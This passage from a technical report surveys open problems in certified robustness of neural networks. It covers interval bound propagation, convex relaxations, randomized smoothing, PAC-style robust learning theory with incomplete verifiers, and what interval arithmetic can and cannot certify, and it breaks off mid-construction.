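# Open directions in certified robustness of neural networks: learning with incomplete verifiers, architecture design, and certificates for other properties

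## What a robustness certificate proves and what was left open

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation from a stated set can change a neural network's prediction on a given input. The term also covers statistical guarantees with a stated probability of error. Research on certified robustness grew out of the 2013 discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make image classifiers fail. Three long-standing questions in the field are why training a network against an imperfect proof method should work on new data, which network designs make proofs easy, and whether similar methods can certify other properties, such as fairness.

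### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that is a small distance from an ordinary input but receives a different label. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces two well-known examples: a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds imperceptible noise, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it that networks may fail to recognise, although people still can. An image built to fool one network often fools others trained on the same data. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the network's error and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

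An attack that fails to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a PGD attack on a small network's classification of a handwritten eight, using 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same region found an image that the network classified as a two. A certificate rules out such images because it covers every point in the region, including those that no known attack reaches.

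### What a certificate states

Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that robustness, the requirement that small changes to an image not change its label, can be stated exactly in mathematics. Nobody can write a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog.

These networks mostly alternate two operations. An affine layer turns a vector z into Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then applies ReLU(v) = max(0, v) to each entry, which replaces negative entries with zero. The last layer returns one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

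The perturbation set B(x, ε) contains the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x, usually all points within radius ε of x in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm lets each pixel value change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps.

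Write fₜ for the score of the true class and fₖ for the score of a rival. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem:

m(k) = minimum of fₜ(x′) − fₖ(x′) over all x′ in B(x, ε).

If m(k) is positive for every rival class k, the true class wins everywhere in the region and the prediction is robust.

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a model and a property and returns "proved" or "not proved"; some can also return "refuted". It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, proves every true property. An incomplete verifier is sound but fails to prove some true properties. It typically computes a lower bound on m(k). If the bound is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

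Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and certified accuracy is the share for which a given verifier proves this. Robust accuracy is usually unknown, but attacks bound it from above and verifiers from below, and the gap between these bounds can be large. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Li and colleagues reported best figures in 2022 of over 90% clean accuracy, over 65% accuracy under strong attacks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and 40.06% certified accuracy at that radius. These figures come from different networks, so the differences between them do not measure the gap for any one model.

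### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU has an active phase, in which it passes its input through unchanged, and an inactive phase, in which it returns zero. Once every phase is fixed, the network is an affine function, and a linear program finds the smallest margin quickly. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They also showed that their algorithm could still prove useful properties. It extends the simplex method for linear programming and splits on a ReLU only when it cannot repair a violated constraint in another way. They tested it on 45 networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow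 up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of phases. The algorithm proved, for instance, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by encoding 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, in a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula has m clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false conditions with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. Its largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Deciding whether the output ever reaches m/3 therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution.

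Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem, and a corollary in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) also proves NP-hardness for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove hardness for networks with two layers and one output, for any input region that contains an open set, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than the choice of region.

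Approximation is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the ℓ1 distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, where n is the number of neurons.

Verification appears to stay hard in the worst case even when the weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian considered networks with independent Gaussian noise, of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, added to every weight and bias. Under the standard assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all NP problems, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed in this way. The theorem concerns the worst choice of starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks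 are hard to verify. Training can make verification much easier. Li and colleagues estimated that complete verifiers could handle roughly 10⁴ neurons in an ordinary network, and up to 10⁵ within minutes in one trained to be easy to certify.

### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential running time by not enumerating phases. They replace the set of values the network can reach with a larger, simpler set and check the property there. If the property holds on the larger set, it also holds on the true one. But the larger set may contain violations that no real input produces.

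The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, layer by layer. For an affine layer Wz + b, Gowal and colleagues work with the centre and half-width of the incoming intervals:

c = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

l_new = Wc + b − |W|r and u_new = Wc + b + |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

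A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. Let v be the input of a ReLU and z its output, with v between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active and z = v; if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive and z = 0. Such neurons are stable and need no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the triangle relaxation replaces its bent graph with the smallest convex region around it:

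z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

All the constraints are linear, so a linear program can minimise the margin over them in polynomial time.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the difference. Let f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. The function equals x + 1 for negative x and 1 otherwise, so its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that f(x) + 0.1 > 0, which is true.

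IBP bounds the first ReLU by [0, 2] and the second by [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. The lower end combines the first neuron's smallest value, at x = −1, with the second's largest, at x = 1. No single input produces both, but the intervals don't account for the neurons sharing an input. The lower bound on f + 0.1 is therefore −0.9, so IBP fails to prove the property.

Under the triangle relaxation, the first neuron is stable, with output x + 1. The second is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so its output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z ≤ (x + 1)/2. Since f = x + 1 − z, the lower bound on f comes from the largest allowed z, which gives f = (x + 1)/2, with a minimum of 0 at x = −1. The upper bound comes from the smallest allowed z, which gives f = x + 1 − max(0, x), with a maximum of 1. The relaxation therefore gives the exact range, [0, 1], and proves the property with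 a margin of 0.1.

This exactness does not carry over to real networks, where errors build up with depth. Li and colleagues report that the full linear program certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact one. It can also take hours or days on one CIFAR-10 image. Many verifiers therefore compromise between tightness and speed. The Fast-Lin algorithm of Weng and colleagues encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), so it can pass bounds through the layers by matrix multiplication alone. On the example above, two such lines give [0, 1.5], which is looser than the triangle's bound but still enough for the proof.

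Bounds that are quick to compute can also be used in training. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, or a mixture that includes such a bound. Gowal and colleagues compute the usual loss with the true class at its lowest possible score and every rival at its highest, then mix this with the loss on the clean input. They found that training changes the network so that the interval bounds, which are very loose on ordinary networks, become fairly tight.

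### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers use the same relaxations inside a search. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), an early example, combines a linear approximation of the network with a solver that chooses the phases of the neurons. In general, branch and bound first computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest margin. A positive lower bound proves the property and a negative upper bound refutes it. If neither holds, the algorithm picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive, and bounds each separately. Each split removes one source of looseness, and once no unstable neuron remains, a linear program gives the exact answer. In the example above, a single split at x = 0 is enough, even with interval bounds. For x in [−1, 0], f lies in [0, 1], and for x in [0, 1] the interval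 bound is [0, 2], so f + 0.1 is at least 0.1 in both cases. The worst case is still exponential, but tighter bounds settle more cases early. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition in 2021 and 2022, uses branch and bound.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives up on analysing the network's internals. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent label under the noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived in 2019: the label of the smoothed classifier cannot change under any perturbation of ℓ2 length below

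R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The reason is that a small shift of the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so a label with a clear majority keeps it. Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly, so the method estimates them from samples, typically 10⁴ to 10⁵ per input, and the certificate holds with high probability, such as 99.9%. More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. The method works with any architecture, and in 2022 it was the only one that gave useful certificates on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. It suits the ℓ2 norm much better than ℓ∞: the usual conversion divides the radius by the square root of the number of input values, which is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

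### The directions that the survey left open

The survey by Li and colleagues (preprint 2020, published 2023) compared more than 20 of these methods. It found that a network trained for one verification method often appears fragile when checked with another, because each method relies on a different property of the network, such as few unstable neurons or stable predictions under noise. The survey closed with seven research directions. Four of them concern faster and tighter verification, other types of model, the use of domain knowledge and logical reasoning, and real-world applications. This report covers the other three.

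The survey called the first direction "effective robust training with theoretical understanding". Verification faces proven barriers, but no comparable limit was known for training. The survey treated two results as known: interval-certified networks are universal approximators, and IBP training converges under some assumptions. The first means that the looseness of IBP does not by itself rule out a good certifiable network. From these results the survey concluded that certified accuracy "could be on par with benign accuracy" (clean accuracy). There was still no adequate account of why robustness achieved on the training data should carry over to new inputs. An existing result showed that generalisable robust training is achievable when an efficient complete verifier exists. The hardness theorems make this a demanding condition, and the survey called for extending the result to incomplete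 verifiers, which certified training uses.

The next direction is to design certifiably robust architectures, starting from the properties that each verifier needs. One such property is a small Lipschitz constant. This constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, so when it is small, a small perturbation can change the scores only a little. The survey also suggested sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, as a route to models that are both efficient and certifiable.

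The third direction is "certification for other ML utilities". The survey pointed to early work on fairness and on generalisation to data from a shifted distribution, and named model bias, toxicity and unlearning (the removal of chosen training data from a finished model) as emerging targets. Some of these certificates still cover the worst case over a stated set, but instead of altered images the set contains, for example, distributions of test data or pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. A certificate for unlearning must instead compare the model after deletion with one trained without the deleted data.

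## When robust learning generalises, with a complete and with an incomplete verifier

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training data. Robustness often fails to generalise. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) describe a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks that reached about 96% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 47% on the test images. Certified training raises the similar question of why a verifier that can prove a network's predictions robust on most training images should also succeed on new ones.

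### Robust risk and certified risk

Let labelled inputs (x, y) come from some fixed distribution, and let h be a classifier. Its robust risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation causes an error:

R_rob(h) = Pr[h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x, ε)].

Its certified risk under a verifier V is the probability that V fails to prove the correct label:

R_V(h) = Pr[V does not return "proved" for h at (x, y)].

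A sound verifier never proves a false property, so every input with a harmful perturbation is also an input without a proof. Therefore

R_V(h) = R_rob(h) + Pr[h is robustly correct at (x, y), but V does not prove it].

The last term is the rate of missed proofs. If a network is robustly correct on 60% of inputs and the verifier proves 45%, the robust risk is 40%, the certified risk is 55%, and missed proofs make up the 15-point difference. The term is zero for a complete verifier with unlimited time, but for an incomplete one it depends on how well the network suits the verifier. Experiments in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) confirm this dependence.

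### Measuring one network and explaining training

The certified risk of a finished network is easy to estimate by running the verifier on n inputs that played no part in training or in choosing the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed failure rate differs from the true one by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, t is about 1.4 percentage points. This bound does not depend on the size of the network or the looseness of the verifier.

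This argument does not apply to the training set, because training chose the network to do well on it. One remedy is a bound that holds for every network that training could return. For N possible networks and failure probability δ, the margin of error becomes

t = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

Choosing among 1,000 networks raises t only slightly, to 2.3 points with 10,000 inputs. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and by the formula it would take about 4.4 billion examples to bring t down to five points, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

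The formula bounds certified risk for any verifier, however incomplete, but the bound is far too weak to explain anything. The open problem is to find a bound that is small at realistic sample sizes.

### Robust learning in the PAC model

Most theory on this question uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. A hypothesis class H is a set of classifiers, such as all networks of a given shape, and a learner turns n examples into a classifier. H is robustly learnable if a single learner comes within η of the best robust risk in H with probability at least 1 − δ for every data distribution, using a number of examples n that depends only on η and δ. In the realizable case, some member of H has zero robust risk. A learner is proper if it always returns a member of H, and improper if it may return another classifier, such as a majority vote over several members.

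The VC dimension v of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For ordinary classification with two labels, a class is learnable exactly when v is finite, and picking any member with the fewest training errors is enough to learn it.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this does not carry over to robust risk. Their construction uses 3m inputs, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each choice of m of these inputs, the class H contains a classifier that returns −1 at one point in each of the m chosen perturbation sets and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers return −1 at the same point, so the VC dimension of H is at most 1.

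Now suppose the data come from only 2m of the 3m inputs. One classifier has all its flaws around the other m inputs, so its robust risk is zero. A proper learner with m examples can choose a classifier with no flaws around the inputs in its sample. That classifier still has m flaws around the remaining inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of those inputs occur in the data. On average, flaws affect at least a quarter of the data, and the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. By combining such classes for every m, Montasser and colleagues built one class that no proper learner can learn from any amount of data. A complete verifier would not help, because the learner lacks information about inputs it has not seen.

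A majority vote over three of these classifiers has no flaws at all, since no two share one. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension and all perturbation sets. In the realizable case, the number of examples it needs is of order

(v·v*/η) log(v·v*/η) + (1/η) log(1/δ).

Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, and it can be exponentially larger than v. The learner finds classifiers with zero robust error on small subsets of the data, then combines them into a vote that is correct at every perturbation of every training input. A few training examples are enough to reconstruct this vote. The remaining examples then act much like held-out data, so this "sample compression" implies generalisation.

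The negative result relies on contrived combinations of class and perturbation set. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) shows that a proper learner succeeds with about D log D/η² examples if two collections have finite VC dimension: the class of classifiers, and the regions where a perturbation can change each classifier's label. D is the sum of the two VC dimensions. Linear classifiers with ordinary norm balls meet this condition. But a natural class is not enough by itself, because *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) constructs perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails even on linear classifiers.

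### From an efficient adversary to an efficient learner

Ashtiani and colleagues also connected learning to the difficulty of finding adversarial examples. In their model, an adversary is an algorithm that receives a set S of inputs and can query the label that a classifier h gives to any point. For each input in S that has a perturbation with a different label, it must return one. The theorem requires the adversary to be:

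- perfect, meaning that it succeeds for every S and every h in H;
- proper, meaning that it queries only points in the perturbation sets of S;
- efficient, meaning that the number of queries grows linearly with the size of S.

H must also be properly compressible, meaning that a scheme can reduce any n examples labelled by a member of H to O(v log n) examples and reconstruct from them a member of H that agrees on all n. Under these assumptions, O(t log² t) examples, where t = v/η², are enough to learn H robustly in the realizable case, and the bound no longer depends on the dual VC dimension.

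The proof reduces a condition on infinitely many perturbations to one on finitely many labels. Running the adversary on a sample S labelled by a robust h, and adding every point it queries, gives a sample T that is only a constant factor larger. If another member of H gives the same labels on T, the adversary receives the same answers, so it makes the same queries and returns the same result. Because the adversary is perfect, both classifiers then have the same robust loss on S. It is therefore enough to compress T for ordinary classification. The compressed sample may include perturbed points, but each lies in the perturbation set of an original example, so the scheme can store that example and a few bits to identify the query.

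Such an adversary is in effect a complete verifier. Given a correctly classified input, it either returns a point that refutes robustness or returns nothing, which means the input is robust. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, make this explicit with a "perfect attack oracle", which either certifies that a prediction is robust or returns a counterexample. They note that such an oracle is generally intractable.

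The 2020 theorem is also narrower than the survey's description of an efficient complete verifier suggests, because its adversary may use only a few label queries per input. Half-planes in two dimensions show how strict this limit is. If the perturbation set is an ℓ1 ball, which is a diamond, any line that separates the centre from part of the diamond also separates it from a corner, so five queries are enough. If the set is a disc, a line can always cut off a sliver between the queried points, so no finite number of queries is enough. With access to the line's equation, one distance calculation would be enough.

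### Tolerant learning

The disc can be checked with finitely many queries if the answer may be slightly imprecise. A regular polygon with about 1/√γ corners fits between discs of radius 1 and 1 + γ. Querying its corners detects any label change in the smaller disc and finds none if the whole larger disc has one label.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) apply the same relaxation to learning. They compare the learner's robust risk at radius ε with the lowest that H can achieve at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. They reason that nobody knows the right radius exactly, so it makes little sense to insist on the best result for one precise value.

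They analyse two algorithms. The simpler one randomly perturbs the training inputs, trains an ordinary classifier on them, and classifies each new input by majority vote over nearby points. In the realizable case it needs about v(1 + 1/γ)^O(d)/η examples, where d is the doubling dimension, a measure of how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. The other algorithm uses sample compression and needs about d·v·log(1 + 1/γ)/η² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even when no member of H is perfectly robust. For images, d grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With γ = 0.1, the simpler method's bound therefore contains 11 raised to a power on the order of 3,072, while the compression bound contains 3,072 × ln 11, or about 7,400, before constants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later obtained a similar sample size with a simple proper learner, for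 classes in which every point lies inside some ball whose points all have the same label.

Tolerance suggests a way to handle incomplete verifiers. If V proves a prediction robust at radius ε whenever the network is robust at (1 + γ)ε, the certified risk lies between the robust risks at these two radii. Low robust risk at the larger radius would then guarantee low certified risk at the smaller one. But the hardness result of Weng and colleagues rules out a polynomial-time verifier with this property for all ReLU networks, unless P = NP. Such a theorem would have to cover only networks on which the verifier is reasonably tight. Certified training is meant to produce such networks, but this does not explain why the tightness should extend to new inputs.

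### Where the argument breaks for an incomplete verifier

The first step of the 2020 proof adds the adversary's queries to the sample. An incomplete verifier provides no comparable points, because it computes bounds from the weights and may return "not proved" even when no adversarial example exists.

The next step relies on classifiers that agree on the enlarged sample having the same robust loss. Certified loss does not have this property, even for networks that agree everywhere. Consider two networks whose margin in favour of the correct class is

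g₁(x) = 0.5 and g₂(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

g₁ and g₂ compute the same function. On the interval [−1, 1], IBP gives g₁ the bounds [0.5, 0.5] and proves the prediction. For g₂, it bounds each ReLU by [0, 1] without accounting for the fact that they are equal, so it obtains [−0.5, 1.5] and fails to prove the same prediction. PAC theory usually identifies a classifier with the labels it assigns, but certified risk also depends on how the network computes those labels.

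Reconstruction from a few examples fails for the same reason. It can guarantee a classifier with the right labels, but not one with proofs. The majority vote of Montasser and colleagues has the further problem that it can be robust without any voter having a certificate. More than half of the voters are correct at each perturbed point, but different voters may be correct at different points, so possibly none of them is robust over the whole perturbation set.

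The realizability assumption must also change. H must contain a network whose predictions this particular verifier can prove robust, not just one with zero robust risk.

Montasser and colleagues gave a learning algorithm that uses an attacker that can miss adversarial examples, but its guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, provided that attacker does not adapt. A bound on certified risk would be more useful, because an incomplete verifier's missed proofs can only make a network look less robust than it is.

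### Bounds for relaxation-based losses

A more direct approach is to treat the verifier's output as the loss and ask whether that loss generalises. The usual tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random ±1 labels on the training inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

risk ≤ training loss + 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the loss) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

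Yin and colleagues calculated how an ℓ∞ adversary changes the complexity. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct label by exactly ε‖w‖₁. If only the Euclidean length of w is limited, to at most W, this drop can reach εW√d for inputs with d values. It then increases the complexity by at most εW√(d/n). They proved that this dependence on d is unavoidable under that limit, but it disappears if training limits ‖w‖₁ instead. They also proved a lower bound containing √(d/n) on the complexity of ReLU networks with limited spectral norms. In their experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the adversarial generalisation error.

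Their result for a relaxation-based loss covers networks with one hidden layer. It uses a semidefinite relaxation, a convex relaxation that optimises over matrices, to compute a lower bound on the margin over the perturbation set. For a fixed threshold μ > 0, the theorem has the form

R_rob ≤ (share of training inputs with relaxed margin at most μ) + C/(μ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

C depends on the norms of the weights and inputs. If the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded, C depends on d only through logarithms. The theorem is about robust risk, but its proof bounds the expected value of a loss that equals 1 whenever the relaxed margin is not positive, which is exactly when this relaxation fails to prove robustness. The right-hand side therefore also bounds the certified risk of an incomplete verifier, which partially answers the survey's question.

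The relaxed margin is the ordinary margin minus a penalty that depends on the weights but not on the input, which helps the generalisation proof. The relaxation certifies an input whenever its ordinary margin exceeds this penalty, and there are standard tools for showing that margins generalise. By contrast, the looseness of IBP and the triangle relaxation depends on which neurons are unstable around each input. A generalisation bound for them would have to show that this pattern also generalises, through many layers.

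*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and *Bridging the Gap* (2024) object that bounds on substitute losses do not control the gap between robust training and test performance. The 2022 paper adds that the training term in one such bound differs from the objective of practical adversarial training. These objections matter less for certified training, which deliberately minimises a substitute loss and aims for low certified risk. The restriction to one hidden layer is the greater limitation.

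### Approaches from 2025 and 2026

Another approach studies the training run itself instead of bounding every possible network. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use algorithmic stability, which measures how much a model's loss changes when one training example is replaced. If the change is always small, the model cannot depend much on the details of its training sample. They compute sound bounds on all the weights that training could reach after such replacements, then use these to bound the change in loss.

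Stability on one dataset does not by itself bound the average generalisation gap, so they also consider other datasets. Let B be the largest instability over all datasets of size n, after multiplying each by e^(−β) for every example in which it differs from the observed one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is at most

B × exp(β√((n/2) ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8).

With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other sound computations, on tasks up to fine-tuning the classification layer of a large language model. The theorem covers general losses, but they did not apply it to certified risk. That would require bounding how the verifier's output changes over all reachable weights. Interval arithmetic could do this in principle, but its looseness would enter through both the training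 run and the certificate.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves a guarantee that holds for all parameter values, with a failure probability that falls exponentially as the sample grows. The guarantee involves no verifier, and one of its conditions depends exponentially on the dimension of the data.

*Proofs as Explanations* (2025) studies certificates made of training examples. A certificate for an input x shows that any classifier in the class that labels x differently would make more than b mistakes on the sample. The paper proves how many examples are enough for x to have a certificate with high probability, and this number grows linearly with the VC dimension. The result does not cover perturbations of x, but neural network verifiers lack a similar guarantee of how many examples ensure that proofs will exist for new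 inputs.

### What a satisfactory theorem would state

Let A be a training algorithm, S a sample of n examples and V an incomplete verifier. The theorem would state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_V(A(S)) ≤ (share of S that V fails to prove) + g,

where g is at most a few percentage points for deep networks and samples of about 50,000. The example of Montasser and colleagues shows that finite VC dimension alone cannot explain robust generalisation. The assumptions would have to draw on the training algorithm, the architecture or the structure of real data, and people would need to be able to check them without a complete verifier.

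The theorem should also allow for different methods in training and testing. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes recent training losses that combine attacks with incomplete bounds to produce networks that branch and bound can later verify. If the final verifier proves everything that the training bound proves, a guarantee for the training bound also holds for the final verifier, but it may greatly overstate the certified risk.

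A small g would not by itself give high certified accuracy. The class of networks must also contain some that V can certify, training must find one of them, and overlap between the classes in the data may limit what any network can achieve. The value of g would be easy to test, however, because the verifier's failure rate on the training set is known and 10,000 held-out inputs are enough to estimate the certified risk to within 1.4 points.

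## Which functions an incomplete verifier can certify

Certified training can succeed only if some network classifies the data well and the verifier can prove that its predictions are robust. Whether an incomplete verifier can do so depends on how the network computes its function, whereas for a complete verifier only the function itself matters. With a suitable network, even interval arithmetic can give bounds arbitrarily close to the exact ones, but for some simple functions no network makes the bounds exact.

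### One function, several networks

In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), IBP returned [−1, 2] on [−1, 1], although the true range is [0, 1]. The network

g(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x))

computes the same function for every x. On [−1, 1], IBP bounds −x by [−1, 1], the inner ReLU by [0, 1] and the output by [0, 1], which is exact. Each operation in g has a single input, so IBP loses nothing on any interval.

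In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give a similar pair of networks that compute the same function but have different interval bounds, [0, 3/2] and [0, 1]. They then ask whether every continuous function has a network with good interval bounds.

### Interval bounds can be nearly exact

The answer is yes, up to any chosen error. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region. For every δ > 0 there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

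[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ (IBP bounds of n on B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. If B is a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

The proof constructs the network by cutting the range of f into slices of height δ/2 and giving each slice a subnetwork that outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. The full network adds these outputs, each multiplied by δ/2. Each subnetwork adds up "bumps" on a grid and caps the sum at 1. The grid is so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. A bump equals 1 on one box of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. IBP is exact for a bump when B lies entirely inside the bump's box or entirely outside the surrounding cells, and it never returns a value outside [0, 1].

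For any input box B, the slices well below l therefore contribute exactly δ/2 each, and those well above u contribute nothing. The slices between l and u contribute anything from 0 to δ/2, which is correct because f passes through them. Only two slices at each end can add error, so each bound is off by at most δ.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to "squashable" activation functions, which can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off at both ends. Most common activation functions qualify, including the sigmoid and tanh. ReLU does too, because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) levels off at 0 and 1. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust at radius ε around a finite set of inputs, and its score stays at least δ′ from the decision threshold throughout the perturbation sets. The paper showed that there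 is then a network that approximates the classifier with an error δ below δ′ and gives these inputs the same labels, and that IBP proves it robust at every one of them.

These constructions can require very large networks. For m input values, Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs per bump in the 2019 construction and 4m + 2 in their own. For CIFAR-10, where m = 3,072, that is 30,717 and 12,290. The number of bumps affects the size far more, because it can grow exponentially with m. For CIFAR-10, even a grid with two steps per input value would have about 10⁹²⁵ cells.

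A cleverer construction could be smaller, but Wang and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can convert every network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, even when the original network is already robust. Their proof uses the problem of estimating, to within δ, the minimum and maximum of a network with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, the answer "both are 1/2" is always acceptable. For any smaller δ the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard, since a network can encode a logical formula so that its maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. A polynomial-time conversion algorithm would solve this problem with a single run of IBP. The theorem limits how fast an algorithm can find the certifiable network but does not show how large that network must be.

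### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied a dataset of three points on a line: −2 and 2 with label −1, and 0 with label +1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. One such classifier is

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

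which equals 1 − |x|. On [−r, r] its true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, r] and returns a minimum of 1 − 2r, so it proves robustness around 0 only for r below 1/2.

Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues proved that for every ReLU network, IBP fails to certify robustness at some radius below 1. A network that IBP certified at all these radii would have to be negative just outside [−1, 1] and positive just inside, so by continuity it would equal 0 at −1 and 1. Their central theorem says that if a network takes the same value at several points, then IBP's output bounds for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points contain that value. Here, that box is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, and its output bounds contain 0. IBP therefore fails at the radius max(|a|, |b|), which is less than 1.

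This is compatible with the approximation theorem, because a different network can serve each radius. For a fixed r below 1, let

S(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU((2 − r − x)/(2 − 2r))),

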